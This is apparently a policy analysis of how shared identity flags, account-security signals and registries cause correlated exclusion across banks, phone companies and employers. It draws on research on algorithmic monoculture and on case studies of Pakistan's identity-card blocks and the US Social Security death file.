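CAEP messages can include more detail. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) allows optional explanations for administrators and users, and defines a "risk level change" message that rates a person, device or session as low, medium or high risk. A receiver that learns someone is now "high" risk gets the result of another company's scoring, perhaps with a short reason such as a password found in a data breach, but not the false-positive rate it would need to judge how likely the flag is to be right.

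### Whether subscribers must act

The framework does not require receivers to act on either message. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide how to respond, from "informational input" to "mandatory enforcement". One service may therefore lock the customer out while another that receives the same warning only watches for unusual activity. The two may also respond differently when the account is restored.

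Contracts and technical guides can narrow that choice. Google's *Protect user accounts with Cross-Account Protection*, a guide for developers whose apps offer Google sign-in, describes a working RISC service. If Google has disabled an account because of hijacking, the app must end the user's open sessions. If Google gives no reason for disabling an account, it suggests that the app disable Google sign-in and stop using the associated email address for account recovery, while offering another way to log in. If Google re-enables the account, it suggests restoring both.

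Services must cut off a hijacker but are only advised to restore the owner's access. The difference is smaller than it looks, because services only have to end sessions, and any wider block is also optional. Oddly, a message that gives no reason prompts a wider suggested block than one that reports a hijacking.

A subscriber may also miss the second message. Google makes only a limited number of delivery attempts, so an app that is offline for a long time can lose messages permanently. Google does not save messages while the developer has the subscription switched off. The framework permits this, and also lets a transmitter discard messages for a subscription that is only paused. An app might therefore receive "account disabled", lose its connection and never receive the message that Google restored the account. The framework lets the app test whether its subscription works, but its management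 tools include no way to check whether a particular account is still disabled.

Scurtescu and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that users be able to opt out of having RISC messages sent about their accounts. The opt-out takes effect only after a delay, so that a hijacker can't use it to silence the warnings immediately. Google's help page for users describes only one way to stop messages to a particular app, which is to remove the app's access to the account. The app then gets a final notice that the connection has ended.

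These standards were written for online accounts. Darimont, who helps maintain the login software Keycloak, lists companies such as Cisco, Okta and Disney as adopters. The OpenID Foundation's executive director, Gail Hodges, expects the final versions to make adoption easier for governments. If a national login used the standards, a flag could reach thousands of subscribers in seconds. It might also spread beyond them, since Darimont suggests that Keycloak could both receive such messages and notify other login systems about suspended accounts.

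### Losing access through a dependency

A flag at one service can block a person's access to another even when the flag is not shared. Suppose a phone company wrongly closes a customer's line because it believes she has too many. Her bank sends a one-time code to that number whenever she logs in. The code does not arrive, so she cannot reach her money, although the bank has not flagged her.

The bank's records may show only an unfinished login, with no sign of the original flag. A thief who had stolen her password but not her phone would leave a similar record. Customer service staff may spend a long time looking for a problem with her bank account when the problem is at the phone company.

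Email creates the same dependency. Many services send password-reset links by email, so someone who loses her email account may be unable to recover her other accounts. Two lost services can also each be needed to restore the other, for example if the phone company asks her to prove her identity through a login that sends its codes to the closed line.

Reopening the line usually fixes the problem if the number still belongs to her. Phone companies reassign old numbers, and RISC includes an "identifier recycled" message to warn services that a number or email address has a new user. If the bank doesn't know her number was reassigned, it may send her codes to a stranger.

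Dependencies between services also weaken the protection of separate credentials. A country may keep bank accounts and phone registrations in unconnected databases, but a flag on a customer's phone registration can still block access to their bank account if they need the phone to use it.

### Why a live query forgets and a copy does not

The routes differ most after someone corrects a mistake. Suppose that the registry flags the woman at noon on Monday and clears her at noon on Tuesday:

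- A bank that queries the registry live accepts her from noon on Tuesday.
- A railway that downloads the status list every 12 hours accepts her by midnight.
- An agency that replaces its whole copied list every Monday evening turns her away until the following Monday evening.
- A lender that only adds names to its copy refuses her until someone there deletes the entry.
- An app that received an "account disabled" message may lock her out until it receives "account enabled" and acts on it.

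A service that queries the source live stops seeing the flag once the source clears it, because each query returns the current status. A stored copy doesn't update when the source changes. Clearing it takes a *retraction*, a message or order telling every recipient that the flag no longer holds, and each recipient must then find and remove its own copy.

Even a live query can leave a copy. If the bank writes "failed identity check" in the woman's file on Monday, the note will still be there on Wednesday, and a fraud model may later count it against her. Correcting the record also will not bring back a job that an employer has given to someone else.

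Copies are still useful because they work without an internet connection, keep services running when the registry is down, and prevent the registry from seeing every check. A status list keeps some of these advantages and limits the damage from outdated copies, because its issuer can set an expiry date after which services must not rely on it. The owner of a blacklist could similarly put an end date on each entry, but this would help only if every recipient respected it.

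### When the law requires a refusal

On most of these routes, a service can decide that a flag is weak evidence and serve the customer anyway. Where the law requires refusal, the flag still arrives through a copied list or a query, but the service must refuse the customer whatever its staff believe.

American sanctions law, for example, requires banks and other US businesses to block the property of people on the government's sanctions list. A business can face a civil penalty even if it broke the rules unknowingly. India's phone companies must refuse another line to anyone who already has the maximum number. These restrictions are lawful and would be easy to evade if each company could make its own exceptions.

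The dealership had no legal duty to refuse Ramirez, since the duty applies only to the person the government listed, not to others with similar names. But businesses have a reason to refuse whenever a match looks possible, because serving a listed person risks a penalty, while refusing an innocent customer may only lose them a sale.

If the government has listed the wrong person, the business has even less discretion. An employee who is certain of the mistake may still have to refuse them, because only the government can remove the entry or authorise an exception.

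Companies may also reserve the right to block accounts beyond the one flagged. In 2021 Google warned in its published rules that it might disable the account of anyone under sanctions or acting for someone who was, along with "any affiliated accounts". Depending on how Google interpreted "affiliated", that could include accounts belonging to people who were not on any sanctions list.

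## Measuring the blast radius and correlated exclusion

When several services act on one flag, they may make as many refusals as they would by checking separately, but concentrate them on fewer people. This concentration does not show up in the total number of refusals or in each service's error rate.

### Ten million people and four services

Suppose that ten million people each deal with a bank, a phone company, a railway and an employer, and that each of the four refuses 1 per cent of them by mistake. This example leaves out lawful penalties and deliberate exclusions.

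If the four services check people separately and their mistakes are independent, very few people are wrongly refused by more than one. But if all four rely on one shared flag, everyone it wrongly marks loses access to all of them.

| Services lost | People affected, separate checks | People affected, one shared flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,605,960 | 9,900,000 |
| One | 388,120 | 0 |
| Two | 5,881 | 0 |
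| Three | 40 | 0 |
| All four | 0.1 on average | 100,000 |

With separate checks, a person's chance of passing all four is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96.06 per cent, so about 394,000 people lose at least one service. The chance of failing all four is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100 million, which is about one person across ten countries of this size.

The services make 400,000 refusals whether or not they share the flag. When they share it, about 294,000 fewer people are affected, but the number refused by every service rises from almost none to 100,000.

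Many real arrangements fall between full sharing and full independence. Even if a shared flag caused only a fifth of each service's wrong refusals and the rest were independent, about 20,000 people would lose all four services.

Making the shared flag more accurate helps, but not enough to close the gap with separate checks. If it were wrong for 0.1 per cent of people instead of 1 per cent, refusals would fall to 40,000, but 10,000 people would still be refused by every service. To match the separate checks on the number of people refused everywhere, the flag could be wrong for only one person in 100 million.

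### When four losses are worse than four times one

If harm rose in proportion to the number of services lost, the two cases would be about equally bad. The shared flag does more harm overall if losing all four services is more than about four times as bad as losing one.

Researchers who study repeated rejection usually argue that going from one acceptance to none tends to harm a person much more than going from two to one. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job offers. If each rejects a different pair, the companies' error rates are the same, but every candidate still gets an offer.

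That reasoning works for alternatives, since a person needs only one job and could normally manage with one of four banks. It works less well for the four services in the example, because a working phone does not replace a bank account.

Losing several services can also compound the harm because people use one service to cope without another. Someone whose phone is cut off can take a train to her bank branch, and someone whose account is frozen can phone the bank to dispute it. A person who has lost the phone, the train and the account may have no practical way to do either. She also can't withdraw savings that might have covered a month without wages.

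The harm can also grow more slowly than the number of losses. A person who has lost her job no longer needs a train ticket to get to work. If one office can clear the shared flag for every service, she may need to make only one appeal instead of four. The shared flag is therefore most damaging when she needs one of the lost services to manage without another, or to get that other service back.

### Measuring how far refusals coincide

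Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure whether several systems fail the same people. They call the problem *outcome homogenization*. Their measure compares the observed rate of total failure with the rate that independent decisions would produce:

homogenization = share of people whom every service fails / product of the services' separate failure rates

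A value of 1 means that failures coincide as often as chance would predict, and a higher value means that they coincide more often. In the four-service example, the shared flag gives:

0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 1,000,000

The highest possible value for four services that each refuse 1 per cent of people is one million. If each refused 10 per cent, a completely shared flag would give a value of only 1,000, although it would lock out ten times as many people. For two services that each refuse 1 per cent, the maximum is 100.

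Bommasani and colleagues divided the rate at which all systems fail together by the product of their separate failure rates, so that high accuracy would not hide the few people whom every system fails. But the ratio can be high even when few people are affected. In Toups and colleagues' figures for commercial speech recognition, three systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent on one set of recordings, and all three failed on 12.9 per cent of the recordings, which gives a ratio of about 5. On another set, their error rates were 1.5, 1.5 and 4.3 per cent, and all three failed on only 0.2 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 200. Anyone using the ratio should therefore also report the number of people whom every system fails.

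The ratio also doesn't separate mistakes from lawful penalties or deliberate exclusions. If a court barred someone from several services at once, that would raise the ratio just as a false flag would. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some total failures are justified, and give the example of people who apply to work as lawyers without having passed the bar exam.

### What experiments have found

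The same 2022 paper tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people more often. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained models on US census records to predict whether someone had a job, a low income or health insurance. They trained the models for these tasks either on the same people's records or on different people's records drawn at random from the same source.

Models trained on the same records generally failed on the same people more often than models trained on separate records. Their error rates were nearly the same either way, so auditing each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. In some runs, though, the models trained on separate records overlapped as much or more. Comparing racial groups also revealed much less overlap than tracking individuals did.

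The researchers then tested *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and got mixed results. In one test, models predicted whether celebrities in photos were wearing earrings or a necklace. The researchers were surprised to find that the models failed the same people most often when trained from scratch, without a shared foundation model. They suggested that the foundation model's broader training data had kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photos.

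Failures also overlapped more when developers left a foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they adjusted the whole model for each task. But in the text experiments, a method that left 99.92 per cent of the model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as one that adjusted them all. The proportion of parameters that tasks shared was therefore a poor guide to how much their failures overlapped. The text tasks had no individuals in common, so the researchers could compare only groups.

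After earlier tests on laboratory models, Toups and colleagues examined nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using eleven datasets of text, speech and faces. On every dataset, all the competing systems failed on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements did little to fix this. When one system improved, only about 10 per cent of its newly correct answers were on items that both rivals had got wrong, although such items made up 27 per cent of those it could have corrected.

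The largest test on real people concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs through pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics used a model for each position to decide whom to recommend. It kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. This arrangement resembled the middle degree of consolidation, in which many separate decisions draw on one shared record.

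Of the applicants who tried for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average, so independent decisions would have left very roughly 3 per cent without one. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4 per cent of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation.

For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the extra overlap, but the experiment's designers had made the fictitious applications about equally attractive, whereas real applicants vary. Some of the people whom every pymetrics model rejected may have been weak candidates, and the researchers had no independent measure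 of applicants' quality.

They also simulated what would have happened if applicants had applied more widely. Of the 939 people tested against 495 models, even the least successful passed 52. Trying more services does not help a wrongly flagged person if every service relies on that flag.

Using different suppliers does not guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to share a wrong answer when both erred, even if different companies had built them.

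Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, since every firm was filling the same kind of job.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could have affected these figures. A later theoretical paper, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), examines the limits of what better training can do about such joint errors.

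These tests show that errors often coincide when systems share data or methods. None of them followed the same people across banks, phone companies and railways, and none gives a homogenization ratio for a national identity scheme.

### Counting service-days

The homogenization ratio treats a refusal that lasts an hour like one that lasts a year, and a lost train ticket like a lost salary. The blast radius takes account of both time and importance, and for one flagged person it can be calculated as:

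blast radius = sum over all services of (importance × probability that the flag causes a refusal × days until restoration)

If every service has an importance of 1, the result is in *service-days*, and one service-day is the loss of one service for one day. In this example, a bank always acts on the flag, while the others do so only some of the time:

| Service | Importance | Probability of refusal | Days until restoration | Service-days |
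|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |
| Phone | 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Transport | 1 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 |
| Job | 1 | 0.8 | 60 | 48 |
| Total | | | | 99 |

The total is an average over many people with the same flag. A person loses 150 service-days if all four services refuse them, and 30 if they lose only the bank account. If the flag wrongly marks 100,000 people, the expected damage is 9.9 million service-days. The number of people it wrongly marks depends on the base rate and the detector's error rate.

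The calculation helps compare remedies. In this example, the job accounts for nearly half the damage, although the employer is less likely than the bank to act on the flag. Restoring the job in 30 days instead of 60 would save 24 service-days, more than the 21 saved by preventing every phone and transport refusal.

The importance weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change the order of priorities. If a bank account counts three times as much as the other services, the bank's share rises from 30 to 90 and becomes the largest. The right weights also differ between people. A train ticket matters far more to someone who travels to hospital every week than to someone who walks to work.

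The number of days is also hard to count, because some losses, such as a job that has gone to someone else, never end. An analyst could count the days until the person finds similar work, or stop counting after a fixed period such as a year. Averages can hide very long cases, such as the five-year waits for re-verification in Pakistan. One person who waits 1,800 days adds as much to this measure as 60 people who each wait 30 days.

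A simple sum also misses the interactions between services. Four services lost for 30 days and one service lost for 120 days both count as 120 service-days, so it helps to count separately the days on which a person has none of the services. In the example, if the four services respond independently to the flag, the chance that all four refuse a person is 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. People refused by all four have none of these services for the first 30 days. The real chance could be higher, because losing a phone line can itself stop someone from logging in to other services.

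The measure works for mistakes, lawful penalties and deliberate exclusions, but the result means something different in each case. For a false flag, all the service-days are damage. For a lawful penalty, they can be compared with what the law intended, which may have been to close a bank account but not to stop someone from travelling. For a deliberate exclusion, they measure how far the authorities succeeded.

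Collecting the data is harder than doing the calculation, because someone has to link records from four organisations to see that the same person lost four services. Bommasani and colleagues warn that privacy rules may prevent this. Linking the records would also create another shared record about the people it was meant to protect. An agency could instead ask a sample of people whose flags were cleared which services they had lost and for how long.

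### Does a shared system exclude more people?

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Critics fear that it will shut some people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared hiring algorithm need not leave more people without work.

Their argument starts from the fixed number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even if they do, a candidate rejected by one firm can still get a job at another, because the firms cannot all hire the same person. The algorithm's second-ranked candidate loses the first job to the top candidate but gets the next one.

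A smaller case shows that the chances can be equal too. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, and all rankings are equally likely. If the firms share one ranking, a given candidate is last, and so jobless, in two of the six possible rankings. If they rank separately, the candidate is jobless in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one in three either way.

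In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the share of applicants who got no interview was highest when every firm used the same language model. But when each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better under a single model, because they had more offers to choose from.

The argument depends on firms going down their lists until they have filled every job. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm instead hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, separate algorithms would give each person a better chance. They answer that this assumes there are more jobs.

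For bank accounts, the fixed threshold is the more realistic assumption. A bank can normally open a current account for anybody who passes its checks, so wrongly refusing one customer does not free an account for somebody else. The fixed threshold is also more realistic for phone lines, and for train travel unless the train is full. If the four services in the main example were four banks, separate checks would leave 0.1 person without any account on average, while a shared flag would leave 100,000.

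Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing may exclude more people where places are not limited. In their example, every film awards show can choose the same actor, so a common ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize. They expect competition to reduce this effect, because audiences would lose interest in shows that all had the same winners.

Competition might help some bank customers as well. A bank could profit from serving people its rivals wrongly refused if it could identify them cheaply. It cannot do so if the only accepted proof of identity is the flagged credential, or if the law requires it to refuse anyone on a list. Hedden and Raghavan compare lending to hiring because lenders have limited money, but the comparison does not apply to an account for receiving wages.

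Their argument does apply to the job in the example. If an employer cannot confirm a woman's right to work and hires someone else, total employment stays the same. She loses 48 service-days, but another worker gains the job. Adding up lost jobs across the population would therefore overstate the loss to society, whereas lost bank accounts have no such offsetting gain.

The strongest case for sharing flags between banks is that separate checks give criminals more chances. If each bank independently stops 90 per cent of fraudsters, one who tries four banks has a 34 per cent chance of opening an account somewhere. With one shared check, the chance is 10 per cent. But separate checks also protect honest customers from being rejected everywhere, so banks need a way to share warnings without making every warning final.

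A shared system can also be better than the separate ones it replaces. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many. In their hiring simulations, firms selected better candidates with a shared ranking that averaged all their estimates than with separate rankings. A flag that pooled independent evidence would probably be wrong less often too, though the people it still wrongly marked could lose access to every service.

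### Bottlenecks

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) uses the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a narrow point through which people must pass to reach opportunities. A bottleneck's severity depends on its *pervasiveness*, the range of people and opportunities it affects, and its *strictness*, how firmly it controls access, from a weak preference to an absolute bar.

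In the service-days formula, pervasiveness corresponds to the number of services in the sum, and strictness to the probability that each one refuses. A flag that four services treat as an absolute bar is both pervasive and strict. If the services treated it only as a reason to ask for another document, it would be just as pervasive but much less strict.

On this view, having many organisations or algorithms is useful only if it gives people more ways to reach opportunities. A person flagged in a registry that four banks consult gets the same answer from all four. A single algorithm can be acceptable in principle. Jain and colleagues imagine a rich and fairly equal society in which one algorithm gives 99 per cent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 per cent each year. They think such a society would still offer a plurality of opportunities.

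The shared flag in the main example also lets 99 per cent of people through, but it excludes the same people every year unless someone removes the flag. An expiry date would bring the system closer to the imagined society, although a person who lost a bank account, phone and job for a year would still suffer serious harm.

Jain and colleagues also argue that a severe bottleneck can need loosening even when there is a good justification for it. This matters most for lawful penalties, where the flag is accurate and there is no error to correct. For example, a government may be justified in stopping a convicted fraudster from opening new accounts, but if the same flag also prevents him from receiving wages or keeping a phone, the penalty goes much further than its justification. The remedy is to limit which services act on the flag.

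## When the identity record itself is switched off

A person can lose many services at once when somebody changes the identity record they all depend on. Pakistan's registry can hide a citizen's record from everyone who tries to check it, and the US Social Security Administration (SSA) can list a living person as dead. India's identity authority can deactivate a person's identity number. In Britain, a mistake in government immigration records can leave lawful residents unable to prove that they may work. Some of these cases are errors and some are penalties. US officials also used the death records deliberately against a group of immigrants.

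### How Pakistan blocks a card

The National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) issues Pakistan's identity card, the CNIC, and can block a card without taking it from the holder. The Sindh High Court's *Muhammad Umar Versus Federation of Pakistan and others* (2017) describes "digital impounding", which makes the holder's data inaccessible from NADRA's kiosks and from the systems for verifying cards and fingerprints. The card still looks valid, but a bank that checks it with the registry gets no confirmation. Because the check is a live query, the block takes effect at the next check anywhere in the country.

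The law that governs NADRA does not mention blocking. Section 18 lets the authority cancel, impound or confiscate a card on four grounds:

- the holder was not eligible for it
- the holder obtained more than one
- somebody tampered with the details on it
- the card is forged

NADRA must first send a written notice and let the holder respond. The holder then has 30 days to appeal to the federal government. In the 2017 case, the judges accepted that digital impounding counts as impounding, but only under the same conditions. They told NADRA to wait at least 15 days after delivering a notice and to finish its inquiry within 30 days if the person came forward.

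Muhammad Umar, who brought that case, had held an identity card since 1974 and ran a business in Karachi. In November 2016 NADRA sent him a letter saying it had already blocked his card and summoning him to an office in Quetta, in another province. An official looked at his papers and said NADRA would restore his data. Umar found out it had not when he tried to open a bank account.

The judges ordered that every regional NADRA office receive a copy of their decision, but the practice continued. In 2021 the same court again called blocking "alien" to NADRA's law, as Dawn's *Nadra can’t block CNIC, rules SHC* (2021) reports, and it was still hearing similar complaints in 2026.

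### What a blocked card closes

Pakistanis need the card for more than banking and train travel. According to the 2017 judgment, they could no longer enter higher education, apply for a job, buy an air ticket or stay in a hotel without it. They also needed it to appear in court, which made it harder to challenge a block.

Suspending a card can also cut off services a person already uses. The Sindh High Court's *Civil Revision Application No.189 of 2024* (2026) quotes an earlier Islamabad judgment, which says that a person with a suspended card loses access to their own bank accounts and that their family suffers too. How soon they lose access presumably depends on when the bank next checks the card.

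A block can also disable a passport the holder already has. In 2018 a special court trying the former military ruler Pervez Musharraf for treason had his card blocked because he had not appeared. Arab News reported that the suspension automatically blocked his passport and that all his bank accounts were frozen.

In October 2025 an anti-terrorism court issued separate orders for each service to try to force Aleema Khan, a sister of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, to attend hearings about a protest. Shirazi (2025), in *NADRA blocks Aleema Khan's CNIC, Passport*, reports that the judge told NADRA to block her card, the passport office to block her passport and the central bank to freeze her accounts. Because the orders were separate, the judge could still have left her bank accounts open.

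A person whose identity record is blocked may also be unable to register a new SIM after losing a phone. A phone company that re-verified its customers would have a reason to cut off the person's existing line too, though these court cases do not concern such cutoffs.

### Citizens suspected of being foreigners

Pakistan's national identity authority, NADRA, impounded 80,847 identity cards in the five years to March 2025 (Kaleem, 2025, *NADRA impounds over 80,000 suspected CNICs*). About 62 per cent belonged to people in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and Balochistan, two provinces on the Afghan border with less than a quarter of Pakistan's population. Kaleem's sources say most of the suspect cards had gone to Afghans, but some of the people affected say they are Pakistani and had already shown NADRA proof. The total includes cards still being verified, and there is no count of how many belonged to citizens,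 so a false-positive rate can't be calculated from it.

The campaign continued in 2026. In June, NADRA's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa office sent notices to more than 1,152 suspected CNIC holders, giving them two weeks to appear or risk an immediate block, according to ARY News' *NADRA to block CNICs of these people* (2026). In August, NADRA gave 741 people in Punjab 15 days, and officials said they would also act against family members, as SAMAA TV's *Nadra serves notices to 741 suspected CNIC holders* reports. These people at least received a warning, but the deadlines were short for anyone who had to find a grandparent's papers.

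A block can last for years and may rest on little evidence. Abubakar Hassan was born in Karachi in 1992 and said his parents held valid cards. In October 2017 NADRA impounded his card after an intelligence agency classed his relatives as a "confirmed alien family". In *Abubakar Hassan v Federation of Pakistan and Others* (2026), the Sindh High Court ruled that an intelligence report alone was not enough and that whether he was a foreigner could be decided only through the procedure in the citizenship law. More than eight years after the block, the court gave NADRA two weeks to restore and renew the card.

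A match with another database can also trigger a block. In the Sindh High Court case *Mujeeb-ur-Rehman v Federation of Pakistan & others* (2026), a man had asked NADRA to unblock his own card and his siblings'. NADRA had already cleared them, but his daughter's card remained impounded because of a match with Afghan nationality or passport records. The judges did not explain in their order how close the match was. They sent father and daughter to a verification board with their original papers and asked for a reasoned decision, preferably within two weeks.

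Bibi Naseema had waited much longer. NADRA impounded her card in 2016 and labelled her an "intruder", apparently meaning someone who did not belong to the family under which she was registered. In May 2026 the Sindh High Court directed her to take her documents to the same kind of office, and nobody had yet settled whether the flag was right (*Mst. Bibi Naseema versus Federal Government of Pakistan & others*, 2026).

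### What the 2026 rulings forbid

Pakistani courts also used to block identity cards to pressure people who owed money. This was a penalty rather than a mistake about identity. In 2016, a court ordered Agha Abid Majeed Khan to pay a sum, and it later had his card blocked until he provided security for the debt. The Supreme Court overturned the block on 18 February 2026.

The decision depended on section 51 of the civil procedure code, which lists ways to enforce a judgment and ends with a general power to use any other method the case "may require". Dawn's *Supreme Court rules against CNICs blocking in civil debt cases* (2026) reports that the judges held this power did not extend to blocking a debtor's card. They reasoned that if it did, a court could also cut off his electricity and water.

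Accounts differ on how broad the ruling is. *Blocking CNIC to enforce court decree violates right to life, SC rules* (Abbasi, 2026) presents it as a decision about a fundamental right. The Sindh High Court's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2026) summarizes it more narrowly, as saying that courts cannot take away an essential identity document without express legal authority. The difference matters because a new law could supply that authority, but a constitutional right would be harder to override.

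Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province already has such a rule. Since about 2018, its procedure code has allowed courts to block a debtor's identity card. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this rule is valid, because the case before it came from Sindh.

In April the Lahore High Court, which covers Punjab, ruled that civil courts cannot block cards to coerce people, whether over debts or anything else. Muhammad Ali Ansari had learned that somebody was suing him only when NADRA blocked his card. A government lawyer argued that the card was Ansari's movable property, which a court could seize to make him attend. Dawn's *CNIC not moveable property; can’t be blocked, impounded or attached* (2026) reports that the judge rejected this because the card belongs to the federal government. The judge also ruled that only NADRA can act against a card, under section 18.

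Another Lahore judge applied the same approach to family maintenance in July. *LHC Rules CNIC Cannot Be Blocked Over Non-Payment of Maintenance* (Khattak, 2026) reports that a court had ordered Nasir Ali Ranjha's identity card blocked in 2017 because he had not supported his wife and children. His wife said he had repeatedly avoided paying while living abroad. The judge restored the card but let her maintenance claim continue.

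| Who blocks the card, and why | Position after the 2026 rulings |
|---|---|
| A civil court, to collect a debt | Forbidden, except possibly in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa |
| A civil court in Punjab, to enforce maintenance or make someone attend | Forbidden |
| A civil court in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, under the province's own rule | Undecided |
| A criminal court, to make a defendant appear | Not directly addressed |
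| NADRA, for ineligibility, duplication, tampering or forgery | Allowed after notice and a hearing |
| NADRA, on suspicion that the holder is a foreigner | Allowed in principle, but courts disagree about the evidence and procedure |

The Sindh High Court's *Mehar Muhammad Aslam v Federation of Pakistan & others* (2026) illustrates the gap for criminal courts. Aslam said he had received no notice and did not know why his card was blocked. A magistrate had ordered the block in a criminal case registered in 2012. In July the High Court left the block in place and sent Aslam back to the magistrate, who was to reconsider it in light of the Supreme Court's decision.

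The disagreement about suspected foreigners affects far more people. NADRA often asks them for proof that their families lived in Pakistan before 1978 or 1979. In Hassan's case, the Sindh judges called such a cut-off arbitrary if it had no basis in law, and held that NADRA could not lightly disregard cards and passports that the state had already issued. But in June a Lahore judge sided with NADRA. Dunya News' *LHC overturns lower court rulings, restores NADRA authority in CNIC cases* (2026) reports that he put the burden of proof on the claimant and gave the most weight to official records from before 1979.

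He also ruled that people must go to NADRA's verification board before they can sue. They have 30 days to apply, and the board has 60 days to decide. If NADRA kept to these deadlines, they would be a real improvement on waits of eight or ten years. However, a poor family may have no official papers from the 1970s, and under the Lahore approach that counts against them.

### How the American death file reaches a bank

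In the United States, the equivalent of switching off an identity record is entering a date of death. SSA keeps a master record for everyone with a Social Security number. *Letter to Jon Koval* (Blumenthal and Warren, 2026) includes a disclosure by Jeremiah Schofield, a former SSA executive. According to Schofield, when the agency enters a death in the master record, the system automatically exports the entry to the Death Master File, a second database that government agencies and businesses use.

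SSA then gives a public version of the list to an office of the Commerce Department, which sells copies. According to American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks*, about 230 companies and agencies had access in April 2025 and received weekly and monthly updates. They included banks, all three main credit bureaus and several state transport departments. A bank that finds a customer on the list may freeze the account, and an employer or landlord who orders a credit report may see the same death flag there.

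SSA receives about three million death reports a year. The Social Security Advisory Board, an independent body that advises the government, says SSA records about 8,000 living people as dead each year. On these figures, more than 99.7 per cent of the reports are correct, unlike the British child benefit flags, most of which were wrong. A bank therefore has good reason to believe a death entry, which makes it hard for a living customer to convince the bank that the entry is wrong.

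Joyce Evans of Baltimore is among those who have sued SSA after such a mistake. Her lawyer told a local television station that she had lost her house to foreclosure, that banks had closed her accounts and that her government health insurance had stopped. SSA can give people like her a notice to show banks and other creditors. To correct their records, they must prove in person at a local office that they are alive. Schofield says staff cuts and an appointments-only policy can make them wait weeks.

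### More than 6,000 living immigrants recorded as dead

In April 2025, officials deliberately added living people to the death file. On 7 April Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, asked SSA to stop certain immigrants from using their Social Security numbers with banks, employers, credit bureaus and state agencies. She described them as convicted criminals and suspected terrorists in the country illegally. The next day, Schofield's office received a request to add dates of death for more than 6,000 people.

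His office refused, because it had no evidence that any of them had died and SSA's lawyers had advised that the request was illegal. The agency made the entries anyway, with estimates ranging from 6,100 to about 6,300. Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* says a senior executive who called the plan illegal lost his job.

Immigrants with permission to work can lawfully obtain Social Security numbers. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* reports that those whose numbers were invalidated had come to the US through a temporary entry programme under President Biden. The White House said that it had ended their legal status and that they had criminal records or were on a terrorist watch list. Schofield says that SSA received no evidence for this, and Adamczyk (2025), in *The White House moves to cancel thousands of immigrants’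 Social Security numbers*, notes that those affected included children.

Ending someone's immigration status may be lawful, but the death entries were false. The government could have marked the numbers as no longer valid for work. Recording the holders as dead affected much more than their work, because banks and credit bureaus already trusted the file and could not tell these entries from real deaths. The White House said the purpose was to remove a financial incentive to stay so that immigrants would "self-deport".

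Schofield also alleges that the department sent SSA a second list in late April 2025, with 2.7 million names. He says that Jon Koval, one of the officials involved, explained the aim in what Koval thought was a private conversation. People on the list would either find their lives ruined and leave, or go to a Social Security office for help, where immigration officers would detain them. If this account is right, people could correct their records only by going to an office where they risked detention.

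The disclosure describes an earlier clean-up with a different purpose, in which SSA added death dates for about three million people who would have been more than 115 years old and were presumably dead. Staff screened out risky cases and proposed a trial batch, followed by a pause of two to four weeks in case anyone came forward alive. Leland Dudek, the agency's acting head, told them not to wait for the results. The pause would have been a simple safeguard with little downside, since these people were not receiving benefits.

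### What later happened to the entries

By 18 April 2025, nearly three dozen of the immigrants had proved at Social Security offices that they were alive and got their records restored, according to press reports collected in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025). In a reply to a freedom-of-information request that July, SSA said that it had updated its records in early June "so this population would no longer appear as deceased".

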